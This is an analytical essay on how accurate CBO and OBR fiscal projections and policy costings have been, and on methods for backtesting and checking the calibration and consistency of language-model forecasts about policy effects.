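The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses more weight. Its square equals the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors. Bias therefore accounts for 1.2²/7.0², or about 3%, of the mean squared error for the next fiscal year, but 5.6²/11.6², or about 23%, for the sixth year. Users could have improved the longer-term projections by lowering them, provided the bias persisted.

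The upward bias in CBO's projections might not persist, because it comes largely from recessions, whose timing and depth CBO can't predict. CBO's January 2008 projection for 2009 was 25% too high. One recession can also throw off longer-range projections made in several different years, so four decades of projections provide far fewer than 40 independent tests.

From 1985 to 2024, CBO's projections of the next fiscal year's deficit were off by an average of 1.1% of GDP, ignoring direction, and were too high about two-thirds of the time. But its May 2022 projection of the 2023 deficit was too low by 3.9% of GDP, because it put revenue 11% too high and spending 9% too low (CBO 2024). CBO attributes 38% of that miss to individual income taxes and 21% to interest payments, both of which depend more on incomes, asset prices and interest rates than on the effect of any one law.

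### Health insurance, tax cuts and tariffs

In March 2010 CBO and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation projected that the Affordable Care Act would reduce the number of uninsured people under 65 by 32 million in 2019, leaving about 23 million. About 30 million were uninsured that year. Two later decisions explain part of the gap. In 2012 the Supreme Court allowed states to refuse the Medicaid expansion, and more than a dozen still hadn't adopted it by 2019. In 2017 Congress eliminated the penalty for going without insurance, starting in 2019.

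CBO's clearest mistake about the law itself was overestimating enrollment in the new insurance marketplaces. It expected 24 million people to have marketplace plans by 2019, and about 10 million did. But many of the people it had expected to enroll had insurance from an employer or had bought a plan elsewhere, so the mistake had a much smaller effect on its projection of the number of uninsured.

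The projected reduction of 32 million can't be scored directly, because the actual reduction depends on how many people would have lacked insurance without the law. CBO expected about 55 million. If that was right, the law, as the courts and Congress had left it, reduced the number of uninsured people by 25 million in 2019. If the number without the law would have been 50 million, the reduction was 20 million.

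The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the 2017 tax law would reduce revenue by about $1.5 trillion over ten years before any effect on growth. Allowing for growth, it estimated that the law would increase deficits by about $1.1 trillion. In April 2018 CBO projected revenue of roughly $3.5 trillion for 2019, and the government collected just under that. This is weak evidence that the estimate of the law's effect was right. CBO calculated that an average error in its revenue projection would have been $171 billion, while the law's estimated cost averaged about $150 billion a year, so an error as large as the law's whole effect would not have stood out.

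By 2022 revenue had reached $4.9 trillion, compared with about $4.0 trillion in the April 2018 projection. Prices had risen much faster than CBO expected, which raises tax receipts with or without a tax cut, and the government had spent trillions of dollars on pandemic relief. Some supporters of the law nonetheless took the higher revenue as evidence that the tax cuts had paid for themselves.

The law's effect on growth is even harder to detect in the totals. CBO estimated that it would raise GDP by an average of 0.7% between 2018 and 2028. CBO (2023) later gave a two-thirds chance that economic growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1% a year over five years, which compounds to total growth of between 3% and 16%. An effect of 0.7% is about a twentieth of the width of that range.

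In June 2024, CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for fiscal 2025, but the government collected $195 billion. Nearly all of the $119 billion difference came from tariffs that the administration raised starting in February 2025. CBO's projections assume that tariffs stay as they are unless the administration has officially announced a change, so CBO had not forecast whether it would raise them. The error therefore had almost nothing to do with the estimated effect of a policy.

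By convention, CBO still counts the $119 billion difference as an error, which raised its overestimate of the 2025 deficit from $95 billion to $214 billion. A voiding clause would have cancelled the customs forecast when the tariffs changed. The $119 billion doesn't measure the new tariffs' full effect on revenue, because tariffs also affect income and corporate tax receipts.

The same review makes a rarer comparison between CBO's estimate of one law's effect and the figure recorded for that law. In 2025 Congress changed the federal student loan programme, and the administration recorded a saving $23 billion smaller than CBO had projected. The recorded saving is also a forecast, because US accounting rules require the government to value student loans by the payments it expects to receive over their lifetime. The administration can revise that value later, so CBO could turn out to have been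 closer than it now appears.

### Britain's forecasts and policy costings

In March 2024 the OBR forecast that the British government would borrow £87 billion in the coming fiscal year, but the government borrowed £152 billion. Part of the gap arose because the government raised departmental spending that October, after an election. But policy changes can't fully explain the OBR's misses. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) found that it had tended since 2010 to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing.

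The October 2024 Budget also shows that a forecast can miss without revealing whether the estimated policy effect was wrong. The OBR expected the Budget to raise GDP by about 0.6% and forecast 2.0% growth for 2025, but growth was 1.4%. Some analysts had argued that the OBR underestimated how much the extra spending would boost the economy. The OBR now thinks that unlikely, since growth fell short of the forecast by about as much as the Budget was supposed to add.

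A likelihood ratio, as used for the Oregon blood-sugar result, can roughly measure the strength of this argument. Suppose the OBR's growth forecasts have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Growth of 1.4% is then about nine times as likely if the Budget added 0.6 points as if it added 1.2. But the OBR lists other possible reasons for the weak growth, including US trade policy, higher energy prices and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. If these took 0.5 points off growth, the ratio falls to less than 3 to 1, so the OBR is right to call its analysis preliminary.

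The OBR has also reviewed costings, which estimate how much individual policies will raise or cost. Costings are closer to estimates of a policy's effect than forecasts of total borrowing are. Johal and Sousa (2016), in *Anti-avoidance costings*, examined 59 measures against tax avoidance, fraud and unpaid debts. Most came within £50 million a year of the original estimate, but more fell short than exceeded it, and they took longer than expected to become fully effective. A £50 million error is small for a measure expected to raise £500 million, but large for one expected to raise £60 million.

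The outcomes in that review are also less independent of the forecasts than they look. Johal and Sousa say they could rarely estimate what taxpayers would have paid without a measure, partly because successive budgets introduced overlapping measures. They relied largely on tax receipts, the judgment of officials at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, and reruns of the original calculations with newer data. HMRC's models had produced the original costings too, so the same mistaken assumption could affect both the forecast and the outcome used to check it.

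Individual costings can be far off in either direction. The OBR's *Evaluation of anti-avoidance measures* describes a 2012 package aimed at people who avoided property tax by holding homes through companies. The original estimate was £270 million, and a later one was about £900 million, because there were far more such homes than officials had thought and those homes were worth more.

The OBR's later *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures* looked at 19 costings in six categories and found that five categories had raised 15% to 65% less than expected. Those figures would make a poor base rate, because the OBR picked most of the 19 knowing they had been inaccurate. Across the more than 80 measures it had evaluated by then, about as many raised more than expected as raised less, but among those with the largest expected yields, more fell short.

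The OBR looked for a common cause of these shortfalls and found none. Random error alone could explain them. If every costing contains some random error, the largest estimates will tend to be too high, just as statistically significant results in journals tend to be exaggerated. The remedy would be to pull unusually large estimates towards the average for similar measures, and to pull them further when the costings are noisier.

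One could judge the measures together by looking at the tax gap, the share of tax owed that HMRC fails to collect. *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies* (Turner and Garrett, 2025) reports that measures announced since March 2023 should together reduce the gap by 0.4 percentage points by 2029–30. But HMRC recently revised its estimate of the gap for 2022–23 by 0.8 points. A revision of that size could hide the whole effect or make it look three times as large.

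### Jobs lost to laws that never passed

CBO has also projected the effects of several proposals to raise the federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. In 2014 it estimated that a $10.10 minimum would reduce employment by 500,000 jobs, with a two-thirds chance of a loss between very slight and 1 million. In 2019 its central estimate for a $15 minimum by 2025 was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance of a loss between about zero and 3.7 million. In 2021 its central estimate for a similar bill was a loss of 1.4 million jobs. Congress passed none of these proposals.

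If the remaining third of the probability is split evenly between the two ends of the 2019 range, the range implies that CBO gave about a one-in-six chance that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate no jobs and about an 83% chance that it would eliminate some. A language model's credence can be compared with that 83%, but no one will ever be able to tell from employment statistics which was closer to the truth.

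CBO multiplied the number of workers the increase would affect by an estimate of how strongly employment responds. Later state increases provide evidence on that response, so this part of the calculation can still be checked. But they can't resolve the national total, because a federal law would apply mostly in states that chose not to raise their own minimum wages, where $15 is higher relative to local pay.

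### Did the ranges hold?

In 2019, CBO gave a two-thirds chance that the next year's deficit would differ from its projection by no more than 1.1% of GDP if the law did not change, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *CBO’s Report on Errors in Its Projections* (2019). Here is how the four most recent fiscal years compare with that range.

| Fiscal year | Error in the projected deficit (% of GDP) | Within 1.1%? |
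| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 0.8 too high | Yes |
| 2023 | 3.9 too low | No |
| 2024 | 1.1 too low | Yes, at the edge |
| 2025 | 0.7 too high | Yes |

The figure for 2022 comes from CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, and the one for 2024 from CBO (2025).

Three out of four is about what a calibrated forecaster should get, but four years are too few to show much. If the range catches two-thirds of all outcomes, three or more of the four will fall inside it 59% of the time. If it catches only half, that will still happen 31% of the time. The four years also leave out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted forecasts generally. Earlier years wouldn't be a fair test, because CBO set the range to hold about two-thirds of its errors from those years.

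The 2023 error was three and a half times the stated margin, and the revenue projections also have mostly moderate errors with an occasional enormous one. If CBO's errors in projecting the next fiscal year's revenue followed a normal distribution with the same average and root mean square error, the middle two-thirds would span about 13.3 points. They actually span 11.9, because a few recession years contribute so much of the squared error. A forecaster who assumes a normal distribution will underestimate the chance of a very large error.

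The OBR publishes fan charts, in which each pair of bands around the central forecast represents a further 20% probability. According to *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts*, the OBR bases the width of the bands on past official errors and aims for a central forecast that outcomes are equally likely to fall above or below. Its tendency to underestimate borrowing suggests it has not achieved this. For costings, OBR (2025) describes uncertainty ratings based on the data, the modelling and how people might respond. These ratings are words such as "high" rather than probabilities, so they have no Brier score, but it is still possible to test whether the costings rated most uncertain have the largest errors.

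### Comparing a model with the official forecasters

These records give a language model something specific to beat. On the day CBO publishes its projection of next year's deficit, someone could ask a model for its own two-thirds range, under the same assumption that the law won't change. The interval score, a proper scoring rule for ranges, can then compare them. For a two-thirds range, the penalty is

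width + 6 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range.

The first term discourages ranges so wide that they always contain the outcome. Suppose a model had used CBO's central projections from 2022 to 2025 but given a range of 3% of GDP on either side. For 2023 its penalty would have been 6.0 + 6 × 0.9 = 11.4, much better than 2.2 + 6 × 2.8 = 19.0 for CBO's range. In each of the other three years its penalty would have been 6.0, compared with 2.2 for CBO's range. CBO's range has the lower average penalty, 6.4 compared with about 7.4, but one more year like 2023 would reverse the order.

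It could take a long time to show that a model projects revenue better than CBO does, and beating CBO for a year or two would be poor evidence of skill. The White House also publishes revenue projections, and since 1982 their root mean square error for the next fiscal year has been 7.4%, compared with CBO's 7.0%. Both miss in the same recessions, so their errors are still similar after nearly four decades.

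A good record on deficits would not show that a model understands what policies do, because most of the error in deficit forecasts comes from misjudging the economy. Costings are a better test. Before a measure takes effect, a model could give a probability that the measure will raise less than the official estimate. Answering 50% every time would be roughly calibrated on the OBR's record, so a useful model would also have to distinguish the measures that will fall short from those that won't. Someone would also have to evaluate a random sample of measures, because the OBR had costed nearly 700 policies by 2016 and does not routinely go back to check them all.

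## How well do language models predict results they have not seen?

Checking an official projection can take years. Language models can be checked faster with a backtest, in which the model predicts results that already exist but that it has not seen. These are results published after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. If the cutoff is April 2026 and a trial of a tutoring programme reports its results in June, someone can ask the model in July what the trial found and score the answer the same day.

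In November 2026, Vivalt published a backtest of this kind on 36 economics papers, and the models did fairly well. How relevant this is to a credence about the minimum wage depends on whether the models had already seen the answers, and whether skill at predicting randomized experiments carries over to policies that nobody can randomize.

### How the answer can reach the model

The simplest form of leakage is memory. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, for past economic figures. Its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for dates before the cutoff and 0.26 points for dates after it. A forecast of 2009 unemployment from this model would therefore be no evidence of its skill. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors also prove more generally that once a model has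 seen an outcome, we can't tell from its answers alone whether a correct forecast came from skill or recall.

A model's average error can fail to show that it is remembering results instead of predicting them. When GPT-4o was given the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on the previous two days and asked for the next one, its average error was 0.50% for days before its training cutoff and 0.64% for days after it. The two figures are close because the index rarely moves much in a day. But the model got the direction of the move right on 81% of days before the cutoff and only 54% after it.

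Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date doesn't work. When told to use nothing after 2010, GPT-4o correctly identified whether quarterly GDP growth was above 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% after it. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only about six of them.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a check in *Fake Date Tests* that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They give a model some economic statistics, tell it to ignore everything after a date several years earlier, and ask for a forecast. Then they repeat the request but move the stated current date far into the future. A model that follows the instruction should give similar forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

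A model's explanation doesn't show whether it remembered the answer. In one example, the model had to forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate for May 2006 from figures for May 2005, when the rate was 3%. Its explanation was that, given the Fed's behavior in the 1990s, steady increases would add about two percentage points. That is sensible, and the rate did reach 5%, but a model that remembered the 5% could have written the same explanation to fit.

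Removing names and dates also doesn't reliably prevent a model from recognizing a case. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors gave GPT-4o a company's earnings call without its names, places, numbers or dates, and the model still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the right quarter. A description of a state that held a lottery for Medicaid would be much easier to recognize, even without the word "Oregon".

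### Searches, dates and the choice of questions

Later information can also leak in when a model searches the web. Researchers often restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date, but search engines enforce such limits badly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested date filters on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Google's filter let through at least one page with important later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

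Some of these pages had changed since their publication date. Others were old articles with new headlines in the sidebar, such as a 2016 article with a link about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

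To measure the effect of leaked answers, El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 yes-or-no questions whose answers each appeared on at least one page. When the model read only pages without leaks, its average Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. When it read the pages with the worst leaks, its score improved to 0.11. The effect would be smaller on a typical set of questions, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks.

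Even a search that returns only old pages can leak later knowledge, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search for old studies of a policy might likewise rank first the studies that later research confirmed. One remedy is to save the pages when the question is first asked. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes storing 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question so that the company's models can search only those.

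The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a 2025 test of settled questions includes one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. The answer must be no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. Backtests built from published papers have a milder version of the problem, because publication bias makes a published study more likely to have found an effect.

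The cutoff date is approximate. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than OpenAI states, GPT-4o gave the date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. They concede that the answer could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. They recommend leaving a few months between the cutoff and the first test question, or using only results that came out after the model's release.

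### Measuring hindsight, or training without it

Researchers can test for hindsight in a model's forecasts without access to its training data. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures how familiar a prompt is to the model by averaging the probabilities of the least likely fifth of its words. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and unusual words tend to get higher probabilities if the text was in the training data. If forecasts are more accurate when the prompt is more familiar, some of the accuracy probably comes from memory.

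One test for memory used Meta's Llama 3.3 to forecast share prices from news headlines. When its forecast was one standard deviation more optimistic, the share's return the next day was 0.197% higher on average. That difference grew by 0.077 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the headline was more familiar to the model. When an older model was tested on headlines from after its release, familiarity no longer made a significant difference, which supports memory as the explanation. The other possibility was that familiar headlines may be about bigger companies, whose shares could be easier or harder to predict. Researchers could run the same test on policy questions if the model's developer lets them see the word probabilities.

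A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a given date. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues built one such model for each month from 2013 to 2024 (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026). The largest have 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They perform nearly as well as ordinary models of that size on general tests, but still lag on several tasks.

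We could backtest these models on old policy disputes. For example, we could ask the December 2013 version whether expanding Medicaid would reduce deaths among low-income adults, and score its answer against Wyse and Meyer's mortality estimates. The test would be free of hindsight, but because the model is small, we would learn little about the calibration of the far larger models that people consult.

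### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

A backtest that looks careful can still leak outcomes to the model. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether each of 675 large cancer trials had run to completion or stopped early, based on the trial's ClinicalTrials.gov registry entry. Most trials that stop early do so for reasons such as a shortage of patients or money, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell which drugs work.

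When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients, which is part of the design, with the number who actually joined. Fezzi used the AUC to measure how well patient numbers separate completed trials from stopped ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stopped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratio of actual to planned patients has an AUC of 0.755 by itself, while the planned number has 0.455. The fix is to use the version of the entry from before the trial ended, which the registry keeps.

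The models also recognized most of the trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact registry number for 69% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 63%, using only a description of the design with the title and registry number removed. Testing only trials with recently posted results didn't solve this, because the outcome was often public long before the results were posted. Claude still identified 66% of the trials whose results were posted in 2025 or later.

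Fezzi then tested the models on 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff. GPT-5.5's AUC fell from 0.84 on the original trials to 0.65 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.74). Claude's fell from 0.90 to 0.72, but about two-thirds of the new trials had ended before Claude's later cutoff. GPT-5.5's result is therefore the better measure of skill on unseen outcomes.

The newer trials may have been harder to predict, which could explain part of the fall. If memory explained Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5, the advantage should have been largest on trials that only Claude could have seen. It was 0.01 on those, compared with 0.24 on trials that neither could have seen. The second figure is based on only nine stopped trials, so it may be mostly luck, but neither figure suggests that Claude was ahead because it remembered more outcomes.

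The audit also shows that a model can rank trials fairly well and still give poor probabilities. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had an AUC of 0.77 on the original trials, but it answered 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 for giving every trial the historical completion rate. A standard statistical recalibration improved its score to 0.148.

### Forecasting economics experiments

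Vivalt tested how well six models could predict the effects of programmes and other interventions. The models had no web access but were given the registrations and pre-analysis plans that economists had filed for their studies. Vivalt then compared the models' forecasts with papers whose results first became public in 2026.

Vivalt started with 100 candidate studies and found 39 suitable papers. Claude Opus 5 wrote 14,103 questions from their registrations without seeing the results, and about 5,300 of these matched a result in a paper. Vivalt then removed questions that didn't match closely enough and results that couldn't be converted to standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, a common scale that allows comparisons between, say, test scores and savings. This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

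Vivalt excluded a paper if any of its results might have been public before the test period. Seminar and conference abstracts had disclosed findings from three experiments, and slides and an earlier programme report had disclosed findings from two more. In another case, an author had told the media about a finding that may have come from the experiment. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any results. They reported recalling results from some of the excluded papers but none from the remaining ones. This is mildly reassuring, but models' reports of what they recall are unreliable. In the cancer audit, models reported recognizing between 89% and 99% of the trials.

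OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so Vivalt scored it only on papers released from May onwards. On these 862 questions from 21 papers, its median error was 0.053 SD and its average error was 0.098 SD. Using the average effect in the other papers as the prediction gives a median error of 0.082 SD and an average error of 0.122 SD. The table compares mean squared errors on the same questions.

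| Forecaster | Stated cutoff | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Mean of the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| Zero every time | – | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error is 39% lower than that of the mean of the other papers. On the questions with a known standard error, its squared error is 55% lower after subtracting the experiments' sampling noise (0.0145 compared with 0.0323).

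The cutoff dates are the best evidence against leakage. Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra, even though its training data ended at least eight months before any of these papers came out and Astra's ended just before the test period. If leaked results explained much of Astra's accuracy, Opus 4.6 should have done much worse. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones each model predicted best, and every model still beat the mean of the remaining papers.

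The test is smaller than its 862 questions suggest, because three papers supplied 611 of them. The registrations of all three included pilot results, which are a legitimate but unusually helpful clue. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, so these three don't dominate the averages. When Vivalt excluded them and two other papers that might have contained clues, Astra's mean squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the mean of the other papers. This advantage of about 40% is almost the same as on all 21 papers.

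Vivalt also compares the models with meta-analysis, using an older collection of development studies. Predicting each study from the others on the same programme and outcome gives a mean squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the effects in those studies were larger, which leaves more room for error. Scaling to effects of the same size reduces the error to 0.035, and the difference from Astra's could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

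### Did the models know how uncertain they were?

Vivalt also asked each model for a range that would contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. Those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained 65.3%, the only figure that differs significantly from 80%. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the width of a range gives some indication of how hard the result is to predict.

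This is encouraging but imprecise. If all the results in a paper fell inside or outside the range together, even the models tested on all 36 papers would have a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 36)). The true standard error is smaller because results within a paper aren't that closely related, but a figure of 75% could still come from either a well-calibrated model or a moderately overconfident one.

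Human forecasters seem to be worse than language models at judging their own accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt studied 53,298 forecasts of social science results, made between 2020 and 2024 for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite informative about the actual effect. But more confident people were less accurate, and expertise in the field didn't help. Academics did slightly better than other people, and a small group of forecasters was consistently good. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the forecasts, recommends averaging even a few people's forecasts and pulling them towards realistic effect sizes.

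Vivalt's result about the width of stated ranges isn't directly comparable with the human result about how sure people felt. Vivalt's backtest also can't show that models beat economists, because it compares the models with simple rules, not with people who forecast the same 36 papers.

A study in *Nature* directly compares a language model with people, though the model is an older one. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. They asked GPT-4 to answer each version of a survey as a representative sample of Americans would, then calculated the predicted effect by subtracting one set of simulated answers from the other. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies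 that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory can't fully explain the correlation.

They also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower for these effects, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effects, which a correlation doesn't measure. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the predictions would make it look likely that two of the messages have effects above 3.5 points, when none of them does. The newer models in Vivalt's study overestimate much less. When two of Astra's forecasts differ by 0.10 SD, the reported effects differ by 0.086 SD on average.

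### A reported estimate is not the true effect

These backtests score models on how well they predict the estimate a paper will report, which includes the study's sampling error. But a credence about a policy concerns the true effect. If a model states its uncertainty about the estimate, one can convert the forecast into a credence by removing the part of that uncertainty due to sampling error.

Suppose a model forecasts that a study will estimate an effect of 0.05 SD, with an 80% range from −0.05 to 0.15, and the study's standard error is 0.05. If the forecast is a normal distribution, its standard deviation is 0.10/1.28 ≈ 0.078, and the chance of a positive estimate is about 74%. Removing the study's sampling error leaves a standard deviation of √(0.078² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.06 for the true effect, so the chance that the true effect is positive is about 80%. The model should therefore give different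 probabilities for a positive estimate and a positive true effect.

Noise can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a study has a standard error of 0.10 SD and the true effect typically differs from a model's forecast by 0.03 SD. If the model treated its forecast of the true effect as certain and allowed only for the study's noise, its 80% range would contain the reported estimate 78% of the time. The model would look almost perfectly calibrated despite its unjustified certainty about the true effect. In Vivalt's sample, about three-fifths of Astra's squared error remains after the noise is subtracted, so noise doesn't account for most of the error on average, but it could for small studies.

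Policy disputes also tend to involve smaller effects than these models can reliably predict. For an outcome that a share p of people have, such as a job, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In Clemens and Strain's large-rise states, about 19% of young people without a high school diploma had jobs, so the standard deviation is 0.39. Astra's median error of 0.053 SD would be about 2.1 percentage points, compared with the 3.4-point fall in employment that Clemens and Strain estimate.

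For jobs as a whole, the disputed effect is smaller still. One of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's estimates is a 1.3% loss of jobs. If 60% of people have jobs, that is a fall of 0.8 percentage points, or about 0.016 SD. This is less than a third of Astra's median error. Models may make smaller errors when effects are small, but someone would have to confirm that with a test before relying on a model to settle whether minimum wages reduce employment at all.

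### A backtest for disputed natural experiments

Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first identified, 37 use randomized designs. The other two, which account for at most 53 of the 1,459 questions, use difference-in-differences to study bans on phones in schools and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food assistance. The survey experiments in the *Nature* study were also randomized, but they measured how people respond to a text, which is very different from how employers respond to a law.

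Estimates from natural experiments can be noisy, and a poor comparison can also bias them. A model could predict such estimates well by learning which methods tend to find job losses from minimum wage increases, even if it could not tell which methods are right. Authors' names could also help, since a model might predict job losses in a study by David Neumark and none in one by Arindrajit Dube.

Earlier research on the same event also complicates backtests. Two papers on California's $20 fast-food wage appeared in autumn 2026, after Astra's cutoff, but earlier estimates of the law's effects were already public. A model that repeated those estimates might predict the new results quite well, so a backtest has to score a model only on what it adds to the existing studies.

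One for the minimum wage could work like this:

1. Choose laws and analyses whose results first became public at least a few months after the model's cutoff, and search for earlier drafts, talks and media reports.
2. Give the model the law, the data source and the exact method, but no researchers' names. Use saved versions of any documents from before the results existed.
3. Ask for a forecast of the estimate under each method that the two camps favour, and separately for a credence about the true effect.
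4. Compare the forecasts with simple baselines, including the average of earlier estimates for the same kind of law.
5. Ask the model to identify the study, and compare it with models that have earlier cutoffs. Count each law as one group of questions, however many estimates it produces.

A good test would be to have a model predict Dube and Lindner's own-wage elasticity for restaurants if every state gets equal weight. Their published estimate was −0.03, and Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's 2026 reanalysis gave −0.38. A model with a training cutoff in 2025 could have read the first figure but not the second, unless a draft had circulated. Repeating the old estimate would miss by 0.35, while a forecast of −0.2 would miss by 0.18. The closer forecast would show some ability to judge how much the disputed choice of weights matters, but not which weighting is right.

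Some policies allow a stricter test, because a randomized trial follows a series of weaker studies. For example, the Oregon trial's results on crime came out after non-randomized studies had reported reductions that were mostly too large to be consistent with the trial. If a similar trial is about to report, a model could read the earlier studies and forecast the result. To do well, it would have to judge how biased those studies were, which is the skill needed to form a credence about a disputed policy. The minimum wage will probably never have such a trial, so a good score on these forecasts would be only indirect evidence about the quality of a model's credence on the minimum wage.

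Collecting enough cases would be the main practical problem. Vivalt's search found two registered natural experiments in less than a year of papers. At that rate, it would take about two decades to collect the 50 or so separate disputes needed to check calibration. Few economists register studies of new laws, so the organizers would have to write the questions themselves whenever a law passes, and pay someone to run the agreed analyses once the data arrive.

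## What can test a probability that no evidence will ever settle?

A backtest compares a forecast with a result, and some policy questions will never have one. A judge can still look for contradictions among a model's credences, watch how they change as evidence arrives, and check the model's record on questions that do resolve. If answers are available but expensive, the judge can also pay to answer a few questions chosen at random.

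### Credences that contradict each other

Suppose a model gives 70% to the claim that a minimum wage rise reduced employment and, in a separate conversation, 45% to the claim that the rise did not. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Someone who bet at those odds would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the first claim is true and $0.45 for one worth $1 if the second is true. Together the tickets cost $1.15 and are worth $1, so the bettor has overpaid by 15 cents even if nobody ever learns which ticket won.

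The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. Lowering both credences by 7.5 points, to 62.5% and 37.5%, makes them consistent. The sum of their scores then falls by about 0.011, from 0.2925 to 0.2813 if the rise reduced employment and from 0.7925 to 0.7813 if it didn't. Although the total improves in both cases, the first credence's score gets worse if the rise did reduce employment, because 70% was closer to the truth than 62.5%.

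Other rules connect more than two credences. If the model gives 70% to job losses, and 50% to teenagers bearing most of them if they occur, it has to give 35% to both being true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on ten consistency rules, asking each question separately. It counted a violation if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its opposite. Because the questions had already resolved, the researchers could also check whether inconsistent models were less accurate.

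The table shows three of the rules. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for questions from forecasting sites and the second is for questions based on news articles. The last column gives the correlation, across models, between the size of the violations and the Brier score.

| Rule | How often OpenAI's o1-mini broke it | Correlation with Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
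| Conjunction: P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The conditional rule was the best guide to accuracy. The negation rule was a poor guide, since on the news questions the models that violated it more were, if anything, more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few models and acknowledge that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models tend to have more of both.

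Making a model consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check perfectly, because the probabilities they give an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to obey one rule made them more consistent on that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 use news searches to forecast 1,587 questions, along with related questions that tested its consistency. Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also made the forecasts fully consistent, but worsened the score by 4.0%. The best method, which used a model trained to read the reasoning behind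 each forecast, improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from using the evidence better.

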